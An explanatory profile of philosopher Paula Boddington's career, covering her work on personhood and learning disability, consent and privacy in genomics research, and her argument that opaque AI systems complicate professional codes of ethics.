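# Paula Boddington: a philosopher's career from bioethics and genomics to AI ethics

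## Training, posts and first work on personhood

Paula Boddington is a British-trained philosopher who works on the ethics of medicine, genetics and artificial intelligence (AI). Her first publications, in the early 1990s, were on the moral standing of people with learning disabilities. She later wrote about genomics, then joined Oxford's Department of Computer Science to work out what a code of ethics for AI might contain. Alongside her AI work, she has spent years working with medical sociologists who observe how hospitals care for people with dementia.

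In an interview for the University of Oxford's *Making artificial intelligence ethical*, Boddington called the move from ethical questions in medical technology to questions about AI "a short step". The people who set up the Oxford project cited the medical sciences in their project summary as an example of a field where codes of ethics are part of how research runs. Kumar (2016) published the summary in *AI Researcher Michael Wooldridge* for the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that funded the project. Michael Wooldridge, the computer scientist who led the project, recommended Boddington (2017) in a foreword as the book of "a philosopher with a long track record of research in medical ethics".

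Boddington has explained the connection in different ways. In 2018 she spoke of a surprising overlap between medical ethics and the "infant field" of AI ethics. By 2025 she said she had worked on both AI and dementia by chance, but she had also concluded that the two fields share the central problem she started with, the nature of the human person.

### Degrees and posts

She took a BA in philosophy and psychology at Keele University, then two graduate degrees in philosophy at Corpus Christi College, Oxford: the BPhil, which is a postgraduate degree despite its name, and the DPhil, Oxford's equivalent of a PhD. She also has an LLM (a master's degree in law) in Legal Aspects of Medical Practice from Cardiff University. *Rage For and Against the Machine* (Lofthouse, 2018), a profile for Oxford alumni, lists all four degrees and gives her college entry as "Corpus, 1980". This mix of subjects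 suits her work, since her earliest papers set philosophy against psychology and much of her later work concerns rules that researchers and hospitals have to apply. She told the Oxford interviewer that she used to skip school to read philosophy in the library, and that she has always wanted to apply abstract ideas to concrete reality.

Her career is harder to put in order than her education, because Lofthouse mentions "various lecturing and research posts" at Bristol, Cardiff, the Australian National University (ANU) and Oxford without giving dates. Some of these posts overlapped. While she was in Oxford's computer science department, she was also working on a dementia project at Cardiff, and the magazine Aeon, which published an essay she wrote on AI, describes her as a senior research fellow at Cardiff.

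Her Oxford title varies by source. It is "Senior Researcher" on the University of Oxford project page and in Lofthouse's profile, "research associate" in the university's interview, and "senior research fellow" in Five Books' *Books by Paula Boddington*. The difference probably doesn't matter, since all of them place her in the same department.

| Post or book | Details | Date |
|---|---|---|
| University of Bristol | Academic post | Undated |
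| Australian National University | Academic post | Undated |
| Cardiff University | Senior research fellow | 2017 or later |
| University of Oxford, Department of Computer Science | Senior researcher, research associate or senior research fellow | In post in February 2018 |
| Northeastern University London | Faculty of Philosophy | 2022 |
| University of West London | Associate Professor of Philosophy and Healthcare | Undated |
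| *Reading for Study and Research* | Book | 1999 |
| *Ethical Challenges in Genomics Research* | Book | 2012 |
| *Towards a Code of Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* | Book, written during the Oxford project | 2017 |
| *AI Ethics: A Textbook* | Book | 2023 |

Boddington held her London posts later in her career. Northeastern University London's *The Hospital Care of People with Dementia* (2022) describes an online talk that she gave in November 2020 with Katie Featherstone, then a reader in healthcare sciences at Cardiff. It places Boddington in the university's Faculty of Philosophy. The University of West London's *How can we improve continence care for people with dementia in hospital?* places both women in its Geller Institute of Ageing and Memory, so all or much of the dementia team seems to have changed university. The Portobello Bookshop's author biography, *Paula Boddington*, gives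 her West London title as Associate Professor of Philosophy and Healthcare.

Her post at West London is her latest documented affiliation, but it is unclear whether she still holds it. Five Books lists it as current on an undated page, and West London's repository holds two of her papers from 2025. The contributor note in Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli's *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists only posts she "has held", at Bristol, the ANU, Cardiff and Oxford, and omits West London. Contributor notes are often short and sometimes old, so the omission is weak evidence that she has left.

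VIAF's *Boddington, Paula*, an entry in an international library catalogue, lists work outside her books, including "Self-Deception", "The Issue of Women's Philosophy" and a paper on heart disease and social inequality. It also lists two works on Australian subjects, one on whether Australia could accept the Spanish model of organ donation and one on the definition of health, with "insights from Aboriginal Australia". The catalogue does not date them or connect them with her time at the ANU.

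### The terms she works with

Bioethics is the study of moral questions in medicine, health care and the life sciences, such as whether a doctor should continue a treatment. Research ethics is narrower and covers the principles, rules and review bodies that govern how researchers treat participants and their data. A research ethics committee might decide, for example, whether a team may keep blood samples for some future study.

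Much of research ethics depends on informed consent, a participant's voluntary agreement after hearing what the research involves and its risks. Consent matters because of autonomy, a person's capacity and right to make decisions about their own life. A woman with advanced dementia may keep every right to a say in her treatment while losing much of her ability to weigh the options. Bioethicists spend a good deal of time on what other people should do in such cases.

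A code of professional ethics is a written statement of the duties that members of a profession owe to clients, the public and each other. The Oxford project's summary described such codes as a framework that helps researchers anticipate ethical problems, and as guidance on what counts as ethical behaviour.

Personhood is the status of being a person, with the moral standing that goes with it. In everyday speech a person is a human being, but philosophers often separate the two ideas and disagree about what confers the status. Some point to self-awareness or the ability to reason, others to membership of the human species or relationships with other people. The dispute affects the other terms, because a rule about consent protects somebody only after someone has decided that she is the sort of being whose consent matters.

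### An article in the bathroom

Boddington's first published work in philosophy came out of a friend's anger. Tessa Podpadec, a psychologist who did research on the experiences of people with learning disabilities, was visiting Boddington's house when she found a copy of the *Journal of Applied Philosophy* in the bathroom. She read it "trembling with rage", according to Boddington (2025), in *Artificial intelligence, the limits of human cognition, and the poverty of 'rationality'*, a conference paper that tells the story. The cause was a 1989 article by F. D. Roose, "Ethics and marginal cases: the rights of the mentally handicapped". ("Mentally handicapped" was a common term at the time. "Learning disability" has since replaced it in Britain.)

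The word "marginal" belongs to a familiar argument in moral philosophy. Suppose a being has full moral standing because it can reason. Some human beings can reason very little, and some animals appear to reason at least as well. Then either those human beings have a weaker claim to protection than other people, those animals have a stronger claim than most people think, or reasoning is the wrong test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* describes the implication for disabled people as "a kind of philosophical blowback" from debates about animal rights and abortion. Philosophers had designed their tests for other beings and then had to address the people who failed them.

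Boddington and Podpadec replied in the same journal in 1991, with "Who are the mentally handicapped?", and continued in *Bioethics* the following year. They had noticed that their disciplines approached personhood differently. As Boddington recalls it, philosophers like Roose first defined what a person is and then tested individuals against the definition, while psychologists assumed that every individual was a person and set out to find the personhood of the one in front of them.

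The difference matters most when the search turns up nothing. Imagine a man who does not speak and takes no notice of questions. An investigator whose definition of a person requires language will count his silence against him and stop looking. One who began by assuming that he is a person will blame the questions, and may try gestures, watch him at mealtimes, or talk to whoever knows him best. The two may well finish with different evidence, because only the second has a reason to go on looking.

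In their 1991 paper, Boddington and Podpadec complained that philosophers were unclear about what mental handicap actually is, because they looked at it chiefly as a problem about personhood. They found that psychologists could define it much more exactly but showed little concern with the values inside their definitions. Their main conclusion was that any definition of "the mentally handicapped" as a class includes a judgement about how people ought to be, along with a large element of social construction.

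For example, an IQ test produces a score, but somebody has to decide how low is too low, probably with schools, jobs and services in mind. Anyone who later argues that a person has a weaker moral claim because he belongs to the class below that threshold is relying on a value judgement already built into the definition. Boddington and Podpadec thought that the category of personhood had the same defect, because it too has normative and social components, and that it can lead people to ethically dubious judgements about those who fall outside it. In the paper, they disagreed with both philosophers and psychologists on this point. Boddington's 2025 retelling, which contrasts philosophers who test with psychologists who search, is simpler and kinder to the psychologists.

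Boddington and Podpadec (1992), in *Measuring quality of life in theory and in practice*, extended the comparison to quality of life, a notion doctors and health planners use when they ask how much good a treatment would do. The paper appeared in July. Anstötz (1992), in *Continuing the Dialogue on Measuring the Quality of Life*, commented on it in the journal's next issue, and Boddington and Podpadec (1992), in *Reply to Anstötz*, responded on the pages directly after. The reply's subtitle, "What we can learn from people with learning difficulties", presents these people as teachers, whereas Roose's title had treated them as marginal cases.

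### Can anyone do without a criterion?

A philosopher who works with definitions can fairly answer that a habit of assuming personhood cannot settle disputed cases. The psychologists' default applied to "every individual", but presumably that meant every human being a psychologist might meet as a client or research participant. Nobody in that setting had to say whether a fetus, a chimpanzee, or a patient who is not expected to regain consciousness counted as an individual. People who disagree about those cases should give each other reasons, and a reason that applies to more than one case is already a criterion. On this view, the psychologists already had a criterion, most likely membership of the human species, but had never defended it. Also, if no observation could persuade the searcher that she was wrong, her finding a person is weak evidence that one is there.

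This seems right as an objection to treating the psychologists' assumption as a complete theory of personhood, but it is a much weaker defence of the procedure that enraged Podpadec. The need for some criterion doesn't justify choosing reason or language, and anyone who chooses them still has to answer the 1991 complaint. They are making a moral choice about whom to protect, and cannot present it as a neutral measurement on which certain people happen to score badly.

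A criterion of personhood also doesn't settle where the burden of proof should fall. A court needs a definition of guilt but still presumes innocence. Similarly, a philosopher could accept a definition of the person and still presume that any given human being meets it, reasoning that wrongly excluding a person does far more harm than wrongly including a non-person. This compromise deals fairly well with severe disability, but it helps little with abortion or animals, where the dispute is about who should get the benefit of the presumption.

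Boddington has kept returning to the subject. In the 2025 conference paper she objects to how people have drawn lines around "central" cases of humanity and excluded others for falling below "some imagined threshold" of reason. Boddington (2025), in *Dementia care*, traces the debate over "marginal personhood" to models of the person that emphasise rationality, language, individual autonomy and cognition, and names the philosopher Daniel Dennett as someone who developed them. She observes that such models often go together with a popular picture of the mind as essentially disembodied and able to exist in many different materials, and with speculation that an AI system might become a person.

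If both ideas are right, a machine could qualify as a person under the same test that a human being with dementia fails. A defender of the test might accept that result, but Boddington draws on researchers in dementia care who think that personhood also involves having a body and a place among other people, and that someone can keep both after losing most of their language.

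## Consent, privacy and institutions in genomics research

Boddington's earlier work concerned people whose moral standing others doubted. When she turned to genetics, she wrote about people whose consent might mean little. Some were too young to decide, and others were competent adults who signed a form before anyone, including the researchers, knew how their DNA would be used.

### Testing children and adolescents

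VIAF lists a paper by Boddington on carrier and predictive testing in childhood, subtitled "A Distinction That Makes a Real Difference". Carrier testing is mostly useful to people thinking about having children. A carrier of a recessive disease has one altered copy of a gene and is usually healthy, but if two carriers of the same disease have a child, the child has a one in four chance of inheriting both altered copies and becoming ill. Predictive testing concerns a person's own future health. For example, someone from a family with Huntington's disease, an incurable brain disease that usually begins in middle age, may want to know whether she will develop it.

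Professional bodies write policies on when doctors should test children for reasons other than treatment. In *Working up policy*, Boddington and Hogben (2006) studied the arguments in these policies and found that they relied mostly on three diseases, including Huntington's and Tay-Sachs. They thought these examples strongly influenced the general recommendations, and that few people had discussed this influence. A committee thinking of Huntington's, for example, will picture a child growing up with terrible news that nobody can act on, and will probably recommend waiting. That may be poor guidance for a girl who has lived with her brother's haemophilia for years and wants to know whether she carries it.

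Guidelines generally advise doctors to delay carrier testing until adulthood, but many doctors make exceptions. According to *Experiences of Women Who Have Had Carrier Testing for Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy*, clinical geneticists in a large European study agreed that testing a 15-year-old would violate her future autonomy and confidentiality, yet they considered maturity more important than age. In an American study, 205 of the 244 clinicians who had been asked to test adolescents had offered a test at least once.

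The English standard for judging whether a child is mature enough to consent is "Gillick competence", named after a court case about contraceptive advice for girls under 16. A person under 16 can give valid legal consent if she is mature enough to understand the nature and consequences of what a doctor proposes, and if the proposal is in her best interests. *When can the Child Speak for Herself?* points out that competence is specific to each decision, so a girl may be competent to accept a vaccination but not an operation. Boddington discussed the "problems with 'Gillick competence'" in a paper on adolescent carrier testing and how legal rulings affect it.

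Carrier testing is an awkward case for the standard. Lord Fraser, one of the judges, had in mind a girl who would probably have sex whether or not a doctor helped her, so refusing advice could harm her at once. A 15-year-old who asks for a carrier test usually loses nothing medically by waiting three years, so even if she understands the test well, her doctor may find it hard to say that it serves her best interests now. Her result would also reveal something about her parents, since at least one of them is probably a carrier too, and a standard concerned with one patient's understanding doesn't cover that. The standard is also difficult to apply outside genetics. Cave (2014), in *Goodbye Gillick?*, found that clinicians face several ambiguities when applying it, and that later interpretation has made these worse.

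### The ethics post at Procardis

By April 2010 Boddington was Senior Researcher in Ethics and Genetics in the ethics programme of Procardis, a European consortium that studied the genetics of coronary artery disease. She worked at the Ethox Centre, part of Oxford's Department of Public Health. The project ran from April 2007 to September 2011 with 10 million euros from the European Union, according to the University of Oxford's *PROCARDIS*. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists Oxford as the coordinator and 14 other participants, including the drug company AstraZeneca. The EU grant also funded Boddington's post studying the project's ethics.

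In *Ethics and genomics research*, slides for an Oxford podcast, Boddington (2010) traced the older rules of research ethics to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which followed Nazi doctors' experiments on prisoners, and to the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki of 1964. These rules were meant to protect individuals in clinical research, mostly from physical harm such as the effects of a new drug. Under them, participants must give informed consent and can leave at any time, researchers must keep medical information private, and refusing to take part must not affect anyone's treatment.

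Much genomics research involves no treatment. Researchers take blood and collect information, so the main risks come from what the information reveals and who gets hold of it. Boddington also asked whether genetics deserves so much ethical attention. Supporters of "genetic exceptionalism" think genetic information is special because of its power and its importance to identity, while others are much more sceptical. Her own answer was that changes in science and technology were putting pressure on the existing rules. That seems the safer argument, because it holds even if DNA is just another kind of sensitive data.

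### From consent form to shared database

*Procardis* (Boddington, 2010) describes what recruits to the Procardis study agreed to. For example, a man in Sweden who volunteers after a heart attack at 58 consents to research on the genetics of cardiovascular disease. He gives information about his health and a blood sample, from which a laboratory extracts his DNA. Staff tell him that the research may lead to something commercial but that he won't benefit, and that he won't get individual results. Some recruits, however, did receive immediate measurements such as their blood lipids.

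The laboratory then examines about a million of the roughly three billion points in his genome, choosing places where people differ by a single chemical letter. Geneticists call these differences SNPs (single nucleotide polymorphisms). If one form of a SNP is more common in people with heart disease than in healthy controls, it may be a clue to the cause. But a researcher who made a million comparisons and accepted any difference that chance alone would produce one time in twenty could expect about 50,000 false clues. Researchers therefore need strict statistical thresholds and thousands of participants. Other teams also have to repeat the work, because the first report of an effect tends to exaggerate it, a problem known as the "winner's curse".

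These numbers are the scientific reason for sharing. Procardis joined three other studies to form a consortium called C4D, which later became part of a larger one, CARDIoGRAMplusC4D. Teams in such collaborations sometimes exchange only summary results and sometimes deposit individual records in a database that other researchers can apply to use. The man could have given valid consent to Procardis without hearing of any of these groups.

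If a team abroad then wants his data for a study of type 2 diabetes, it is unclear whether his consent covers it. Diabetes is closely connected with heart disease, as are body mass index and inflammation. One ethics committee might decide that it does, while another might tell the team to ask him again. Asking again means tracing thousands of people, some of whom will have moved or died. The team may also work under different privacy laws from those in Sweden. As Boddington noted, some people argue that anyone who contributes to medical research probably wants scientists to make full use of the samples. That may well be true of most volunteers, but it may not be true of him.

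If a Procardis participant changes his mind, the study can stop using his blood, but once researchers have used his data and published the results, removing him from them is hard or impossible. His children also have a stake, since each of them inherited half of his DNA. Procardis recruited 2,658 pairs of siblings with heart disease and 1,189 family trios, so some relatives signed their own consent forms. But a daughter who did not take part gave no consent, even though information about her father's inherited risks is partly information about her.

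In 2010, genetic information would have been of little use to an insurer. Boddington cited recent work which found that adding every known genetic risk factor for cardiovascular disease made risk scores no more accurate than conventional measures did. A person's cholesterol and smoking habits were probably better guides to their risk than their genome. Genetic prediction could improve, though, and a research database would still hold that person's DNA.

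### Hiding a participant's identity

Researchers had usually protected participants by removing names and other identifying details, or by releasing only totals for a whole group. *Assessing the Privacy Risks of Data Sharing in Genomics*, a 2010 paper by Heeney, Hawkins, Boddington and two others, argued that this was "increasingly untenable" in genomics. It drew on other researchers' demonstrations, rather than new experiments, and on the methods national statistics offices use to protect census data.

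They cited an estimate that 75 to 100 SNPs are enough to identify a person, and the man in Sweden supplied a million. In 2008 a team led by Nils Homer had shown how to detect one person's DNA in pooled genetic data by comparing the pool with that person's genotype and a reference population. Someone who already had a sample of the man's DNA might therefore discover from group totals that he was among the patients with heart disease. The Wellcome Trust and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) removed open web access to such data the same year.

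Heeney and colleagues concluded from cases like this one that whether a person is identifiable depends partly on the dataset and partly on what other information someone could compare it with, which they called the "data environment". Their example was a 24-year-old widow with an unusual genetic condition in a small town. Removing her name protects her very little if a neighbour or a local newspaper can supply it.

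They also recommended that anyone planning to release data imagine a "data intruder", a person with a reason to find out who is in it. The intruder might work for an insurer or the police, or be an adopted person looking for relatives. An intruder may even be able to deduce information missing from the dataset. When James Watson, one of the discoverers of the structure of DNA, published his genome, he withheld information about one gene, ApoE, but other scientists showed that they could infer it from the rest.

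Heeney and colleagues made fairly modest recommendations. They thought that giving only legitimate academic researchers access would remove much of the risk, and that commercial and forensic uses needed careful rules. They did not want researchers to stop sharing data, but they called it "both unrealistic and irresponsible" to promise participants absolute confidentiality. Thousands of people had already signed forms containing such promises, and contacting them all again might be impracticable, so they suggested realistic assurances and open public discussion.

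The paper is better on what an intruder could do than on how often it happens. It doesn't estimate how many participants have been harmed, and its clearest case of discrimination, against African Americans with sickle cell trait in the 1970s, predates shared genomic databases. But the risk was real, since police had already matched crime-scene DNA to a person in a biomedical dataset. The damage is also hard to undo because people can't change their DNA sequence the way a victim of identity theft can change bank accounts.

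In *Consent forms in genomics*, Boddington, Curren and colleagues reviewed a selection of consent forms from European genome-wide studies and found four elements in every one. UK law required only two of them. The other two presumably came from custom or from what ethics committees expected, which suggests that institutions shape consent at least as much as the law does.

### The 2012 book

In *Ethical Challenges in Genomics Research*, Boddington (2012) turned her experience at Procardis into a ten-chapter textbook. She argued that science and technology were outpacing the older regulations, and that people who want to do better have to understand the institutions where research takes place. Her first chapter, "The 'Ethics Job'", concerns her own role as an in-house ethicist. An in-house ethicist can learn the science from colleagues and raise a problem before the consent forms go out, but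 also depends on the goodwill of the people whose work she examines.

The chapter on autonomy discusses evidence about how people make choices. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks, and in the best-known version about two thirds continued to the highest voltage. If people defer to authority that readily, a signed hospital consent form is weaker evidence of a free decision than is usually assumed in research ethics. Milgram's volunteers were under pressure to continue with something that distressed them, whereas giving blood for a study is easy and most people would probably agree to it anyway. The comparison is therefore limited, but it is still a reason not to treat a signed form as proof of a free decision.

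Boddington also discusses the pressures on researchers, including lack of time, social conformity and the diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group assumes that somebody else will act. This could easily happen in a consortium of 15 institutions. She gives examples of good conduct too, such as the researchers who warned the NIH about privacy risks.

In the later chapters, Boddington asks how far researchers' duties extend. If a Procardis scientist noticed a dangerous variant in the Swedish volunteer's DNA, she would have to decide whether to tell him, even though his consent form ruled out individual results. People who favour telling participants often appeal to "respect for persons", and Boddington gives a chapter to the use and misuse of that phrase. She considers recent calls for genomics researchers to take on more responsibilities, and asks whether researchers in a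 network owe participants a legal duty of care. In the final chapter, she weighs the value of shared knowledge against people's control over their personal information, and asks whether anyone owns their genetic information.

David Resnik, an American bioethicist, highly recommended Boddington's book in *Monash Bioethics Review* in 2014, in a passage that her publisher quotes. He called it a "useful and informative introduction" and thought that experts and policymakers would find parts of it interesting. The publisher also named research participants among the intended readers. In *Ethical Challenges in Genomics Research*, a review for BioNews, the newsletter of the charity Progress Educational Trust, the reviewer praised the writing but expected most readers to be researchers. The reviewer thought that participants and policymakers would probably find the book too detailed, and that conclusions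 in bullet points might have helped them. The reviewer also complained mildly that much of the first half introduces general medical ethics before reaching genomics.

These opinions are compatible, because a policymaker can find a discussion interesting and still be unable to use it when short of time. The slow start seems to follow from Boddington's purpose. She spends a chapter teaching readers to find the arguments and assumptions in an article on ethics, which is worth the time for a scientist new to the subject but probably less so for a reader who already knows it.

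### Broad consent and its alternatives in 2026

Genomic studies have typically relied on broad consent, in which a participant agrees in advance to any future research that an ethics committee approves. Haas, Madelli and colleagues (2026), in *Individuals’ preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing*, examined what people chose when they had an alternative. Their 18,212 participants were in an Australian project that offered couples carrier screening for severe childhood diseases. They could answer ten optional questions about future use of their samples and data, and those who skipped the questions gave broad consent.

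Only 23.5% of the people surveyed responded. Of those 4,288 respondents, 78.2% would share their data with universities and 59.2% with governments, but only 33.7% with commercial organisations. A consortium like Procardis, which had a drug company among its partners, could have expected clear agreement from about a third of them. Nearly 60% wanted to be notified every time someone shared their data.

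The layout of the enrolment website probably explains more of the other 76.5% than any settled view about consent, including contentment with broad consent. Most people enrolled through this website, where the questions were on a separate page, and 91.3% of the website users who made no choices had never opened that page. A much smaller number enrolled through a different system that led everyone to the questions. There, 75 of 86 people answered without help, and all 132 people in a pilot group answered with staff beside them.

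Haas and colleagues recommend more flexible arrangements, including "dynamic consent", which allows participants to change their choices online during a study. Few people used the option. The 282 who did made 1,785 changes, and website users made about 60% of theirs within an hour of their first answers. The most cautious group was people from couples who had contacted the project with questions about their data. The nineteen of them who filled in the page chose "yes" 26.3% of the time, compared with 65.8% for everyone who answered. They may have become wary after hearing the replies or asked because they were already wary.

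## Codes of ethics for AI and the problem of control

In genomics, Boddington had worked with existing rules that no longer fitted the science, but AI researchers had fewer rules to work with. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) and the Association for Computing Machinery had codes for their own members, but Davey noted in *Towards a Code of Ethics in Artificial Intelligence with Paula Boddington* (2017) that no concrete framework covered everyone who developed AI. Boddington and two Oxford colleagues set out to do the preliminary work for one.

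### The Oxford project

The money came from a grants programme that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) launched in 2015, after Elon Musk promised $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. FLI chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, according to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Most projects were to start by September 2015 and could run for up to three years. FLI's later *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives the total for the round as $6.5 million.

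The Future of Life Institute (FLI) recommended $125,000 for Oxford's code of ethics project, according to its grant list in *Towards a Code of Ethics for AI Research* (2023). The project was one of the smaller ones in a round in which FLI also recommended $1.5 million for a policy research centre under the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Wooldridge and Boddington worked with Peter Millican, an Oxford philosopher. They planned to study how scientists and doctors use codes of ethics, then apply the lessons to medical AI, self-driving vehicles and automated trading. They also wanted to know whether a research code could reduce the risks of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

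They organised two workshops in 2016. The first, in Oxford on 8 June, gathered people from nearby centres that worked on AI and ethics. The second, held with extra funding from FLI, was at a major AI conference in New York on 9 July. Boddington presented a paper there, *The Distinctiveness of AI Ethics, and Implications for Ethical Codes* (2016), which listed seven areas where AI raises distinctive or acute ethical problems. The list began with hype and its consequences, and included uncertainty about how the technology would develop.

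Boddington, Millican and Wooldridge then edited a special issue of the journal *Minds and Machines*, published in 2017. Three of its four papers had been on the University of Oxford's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* programme for the New York workshop. In their introduction, *Minds and Machines Special Edition*, they called the question of human control over machines "critical". They pointed out that legislators had written most laws for human beings, who have intentions and a limited speed of thought. A trading program may act far faster, and it is unclear what would count as its intending to manipulate a market.

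The fourth paper, by Kyle Bogosian, considered whether programmers could make machines act ethically when people disagree about ethics. He favoured a procedure that counts each rival moral theory's verdict on what to do as a vote, with more weight for theories that seem more likely to be true. The editors were doubtful and suggested keeping a human involved in the decision. They also thought that choosing between different people's moral views might be more a political problem than a moral one.

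Boddington also joined an IEEE initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems. She sat on its committee for mapping organisations in the field, spent some time on a sub-committee on lethal autonomous weapons, and contributed to P7000, a model process for addressing ethical concerns during system design. In the preface to her 2017 book, she called her participation "small" but said it had helped her considerably.

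Boddington had no part in the best-known statement of principles from those years, the Asilomar AI Principles. Participants drew them up in January 2017 at a five-day meeting hosted by FLI at Asilomar in California. FLI had invited its grant recipients to present their progress there. In a note in the University of Oxford's *Events and News*, Boddington asked readers to bear in mind that "our grant was not represented for reasons beyond my control". She did not give the reasons, but said she looked forward to discussing the principles in detail.

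### A robot on a hospital ward

Britain already had a set of principles for robots. A group of researchers drafted them in 2010 for the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public research funder, and put them online in 2011. Boden, Bryson and colleagues formally published them in *Principles of robotics* (2017). The second of the five principles makes humans, not robots, the responsible agents. The third treats robots as products that their makers should design to be safe and secure, and the fifth requires that a person be legally responsible for each robot.

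Boddington presented her criticisms at a workshop in Sheffield in April 2016. In the published version, *EPSRC principles of robotics* (Boddington, 2017), she called safety "a minimum ethical goal". Consumer law has long required products to be safe and fit for purpose, so a principle requiring safe products adds little. She thought it was harder to work out what a robot's purpose is in a place as complicated as a hospital.

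Her example was a robot that helps patients drink. Many elderly patients become dehydrated, sometimes because they cannot reach or manage a cup, and dehydration can make them confused. Even if the robot never spills, scalds anyone or gives too much, patients who drink more may wet the bed more often, and staff may respond by fitting catheters. Some patients will then become incontinent, and those who do so in hospital rarely recover. They may need specialist accommodation and occupy a bed while they wait for it. Other patients will fall on the way to the toilet. Boddington thought such problems could be worst when the robot worked especially well.

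She also pointed out that if robots cannot be responsible, as the second principle implies, a hospital that replaces a care assistant with a robot has to move the assistant's responsibilities to someone else or lose track of them. Colleagues may start to see a mistake they would once have put down to carelessness as a problem with a machine. She thought it may be unrealistic to name one responsible person in such a setting. She wanted robot makers to test their products on real wards, respect local rules as well as the law, and agree with users on who is responsible for what.

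The weak part of the commentary is her definition of safety, which covers disruption to psychological, social and moral values as well as physical harm. This makes nearly any objection to a robot a safety objection, and no manufacturer could test for all of them. The example doesn't need such a broad definition, because falls are physical harm on even the narrowest one. Extra nurses who helped patients drink might not cause as many wet beds as a robot would, because a nurse who brings a drink can also notice that the patient needs the toilet. Boddington observed that junior staff do much of this work and that managers and auditors may not see it, so a designer could easily leave it out.

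### The argument from control

The drinking robot at least does what its designers intended. Boddington (2017), in *Towards a Code of Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, also dealt with systems whose developers cannot be sure what they will do. Her central argument, which she repeated in articles and interviews that year, runs roughly as follows:

1. A code of professional ethics commits professionals to provide benefits and avoid harm through the goods and services they supply.
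2. Professionals can keep that commitment only if they have adequate control over those goods and services.
3. Developers of opaque learning systems often lack that control, because they cannot fully explain or predict what the systems do.
4. So the authors of a code for AI cannot simply copy the code of an older profession.

Professions have codes of ethics because professionals know things that their clients do not, which gives them power over people who have to trust them. As Boddington put it on the project's University of Oxford website, drugs can cure or kill, and bridges can link communities or collapse. Codes therefore require competence, honesty and care to avoid harm, and many include procedures for reporting misconduct. Such codes make little sense unless the professional can affect how the drug or the bridge turns out.

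AI disturbs this arrangement in two ways. First, the gap in knowledge between professional and client is smaller than usual in one respect, because the developer may not understand the system's decisions either. Second, codes of ethics usually cover the conduct of professionals and the effects of their products, but a code for AI also needs to cover the behaviour of autonomous systems themselves.

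Learning systems are opaque because of how developers build them. To make a neural network recognise tumours, a training procedure adjusts a very large number of numerical settings until the network's answers match the examples. Developers do not write the rules it follows, and nobody can easily read an explanation from the settings. Slowing the system down would not make them easier to interpret, although Davey attributes the problem to the speed of these systems.

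A structural engineer designing a footbridge knows how strong the steel is, calculates the load and adds a margin for error. If the bridge falls, she cannot plead ignorance. "You have to be able to work it out mathematically," Boddington told Davey. By contrast, a developer building a system to detect tumours in chest X-rays trains it on labelled X-rays, tests it on others, and finds, say, that it detects 94 of every 100 tumours. She does not know which tumours it will miss next, and it may do worse at a hospital with different scanners. When it misses one, she can truthfully say she could not have foreseen that particular mistake.

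But she still controls a great deal. She chooses the training data and the tests, decides which hospitals may use the system, writes the warnings and can withdraw it. A code can hold her responsible for all of that. It may be unfair to blame her for a single missed tumour, but if the system does badly with older scanners and she never tested it on them, she can't easily excuse herself by saying she didn't know. The third premise is therefore true of individual outputs but much less true of the decision to release a system. Boddington's conclusion still holds, since she claimed only that nobody can copy the old codes unchanged. The difference between outputs and release also suggests that a new code should emphasise testing and the conditions of release.

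One of Davey's examples supports this reading. Courts in several American states used an algorithm from the company Northpointe to predict which defendants would commit further crimes. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Davey presents the case as a preview of the dangers of systems that people don't fully understand. Yet the journalists did not need to understand how the algorithm worked. They compared its predictions with what the defendants went on to do, which the company or the courts could also have done.

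### Doctors don't know everything either

Doctors are an obvious counterexample to the argument. They prescribe drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, and they often can't tell which patient will react badly, yet medicine has some of the oldest and most influential codes of ethics. Developers presumably don't need an engineer's certainty to have a code either.

Boddington accepted that doctors have blind spots and that people generally tolerate this "balance of risk", but she thought medicine still assumes a reasonable level of control. She proposed that AI developers who cannot guarantee control should at least tell people how much they know, how much they don't know and what the risks are. She told Davey that ethics concerns how people justify themselves to others, so "transparency is a key ethical virtue".

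This answer gives the objector most of what he wants. A drug trial can measure how often a side effect occurs without explaining it, and the developer of the X-ray system can do the same for errors. Once she publishes the error rates, her position is fairly close to a drug company's, but a company may update its software every few weeks, after which the published rates may be wrong. A developer can also disclose only the ignorance she knows about, so the warnings will omit any failure that nobody has looked for.

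Disclosure also helps people most when they can refuse. A patient may be able to ask for a human radiologist, but a defendant can't ask for a judge who hasn't seen an algorithm's score. Boddington had already learned from her work on genomics that a signed consent form can do little when nobody knows what will happen to the data.

AI developers also differ from doctors in their professional standing. In an article for the Irish publication eolas Magazine, Boddington noted that people can readily produce AI without any professional accreditation. A doctor who breaks the rules may lose the right to practise, but many AI developers belong to no body that could expel them, so even a perfectly written code would lack this sanction. This problem may be harder to solve than that of control, because better testing and better explanations would give developers more control but would not make AI development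 an accredited profession.

### Principles, standards and window dressing

In her 2017 book, Boddington asked whether codes of ethics can make a situation worse and answered "Yes" in a section title. On the University of Oxford project website, she gave the example of Enron, the American energy company that had an inspiring code of ethics and collapsed after massive mismanagement. She thought a code needed formal support, such as protection for whistleblowers, and colleagues who took its values seriously. In *Organisations and Codes*, part of the book's last chapter, she warned that AI companies might be especially tempted to publish a fine-sounding code just to ward off criticism.

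This helps to explain why she told Lofthouse in 2018 that the Asilomar Principles were "very vague and aspirational" and that she much preferred the practical work of the IEEE. The IEEE was then developing standards on bias in algorithms, transparency, control of personal data and ethics in system design. She had been somewhat gentler a few months earlier in *Rocky ethical territory to traverse to reach AI code*, where she allowed that broad principles could be a useful starting point for discussion, especially when they stress the values that AI is most likely to challenge and explain why.

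An engineer learns almost nothing about what to do from the principle that AI should respect human values. A standard can require her to list the people a system will affect, record their objections and show what she changed in response, and a colleague can check whether she did it. Boddington had worked on the IEEE's standards and had not attended Asilomar, so she was not a neutral judge. But she was also criticising principles that came out of her own funder's meeting.

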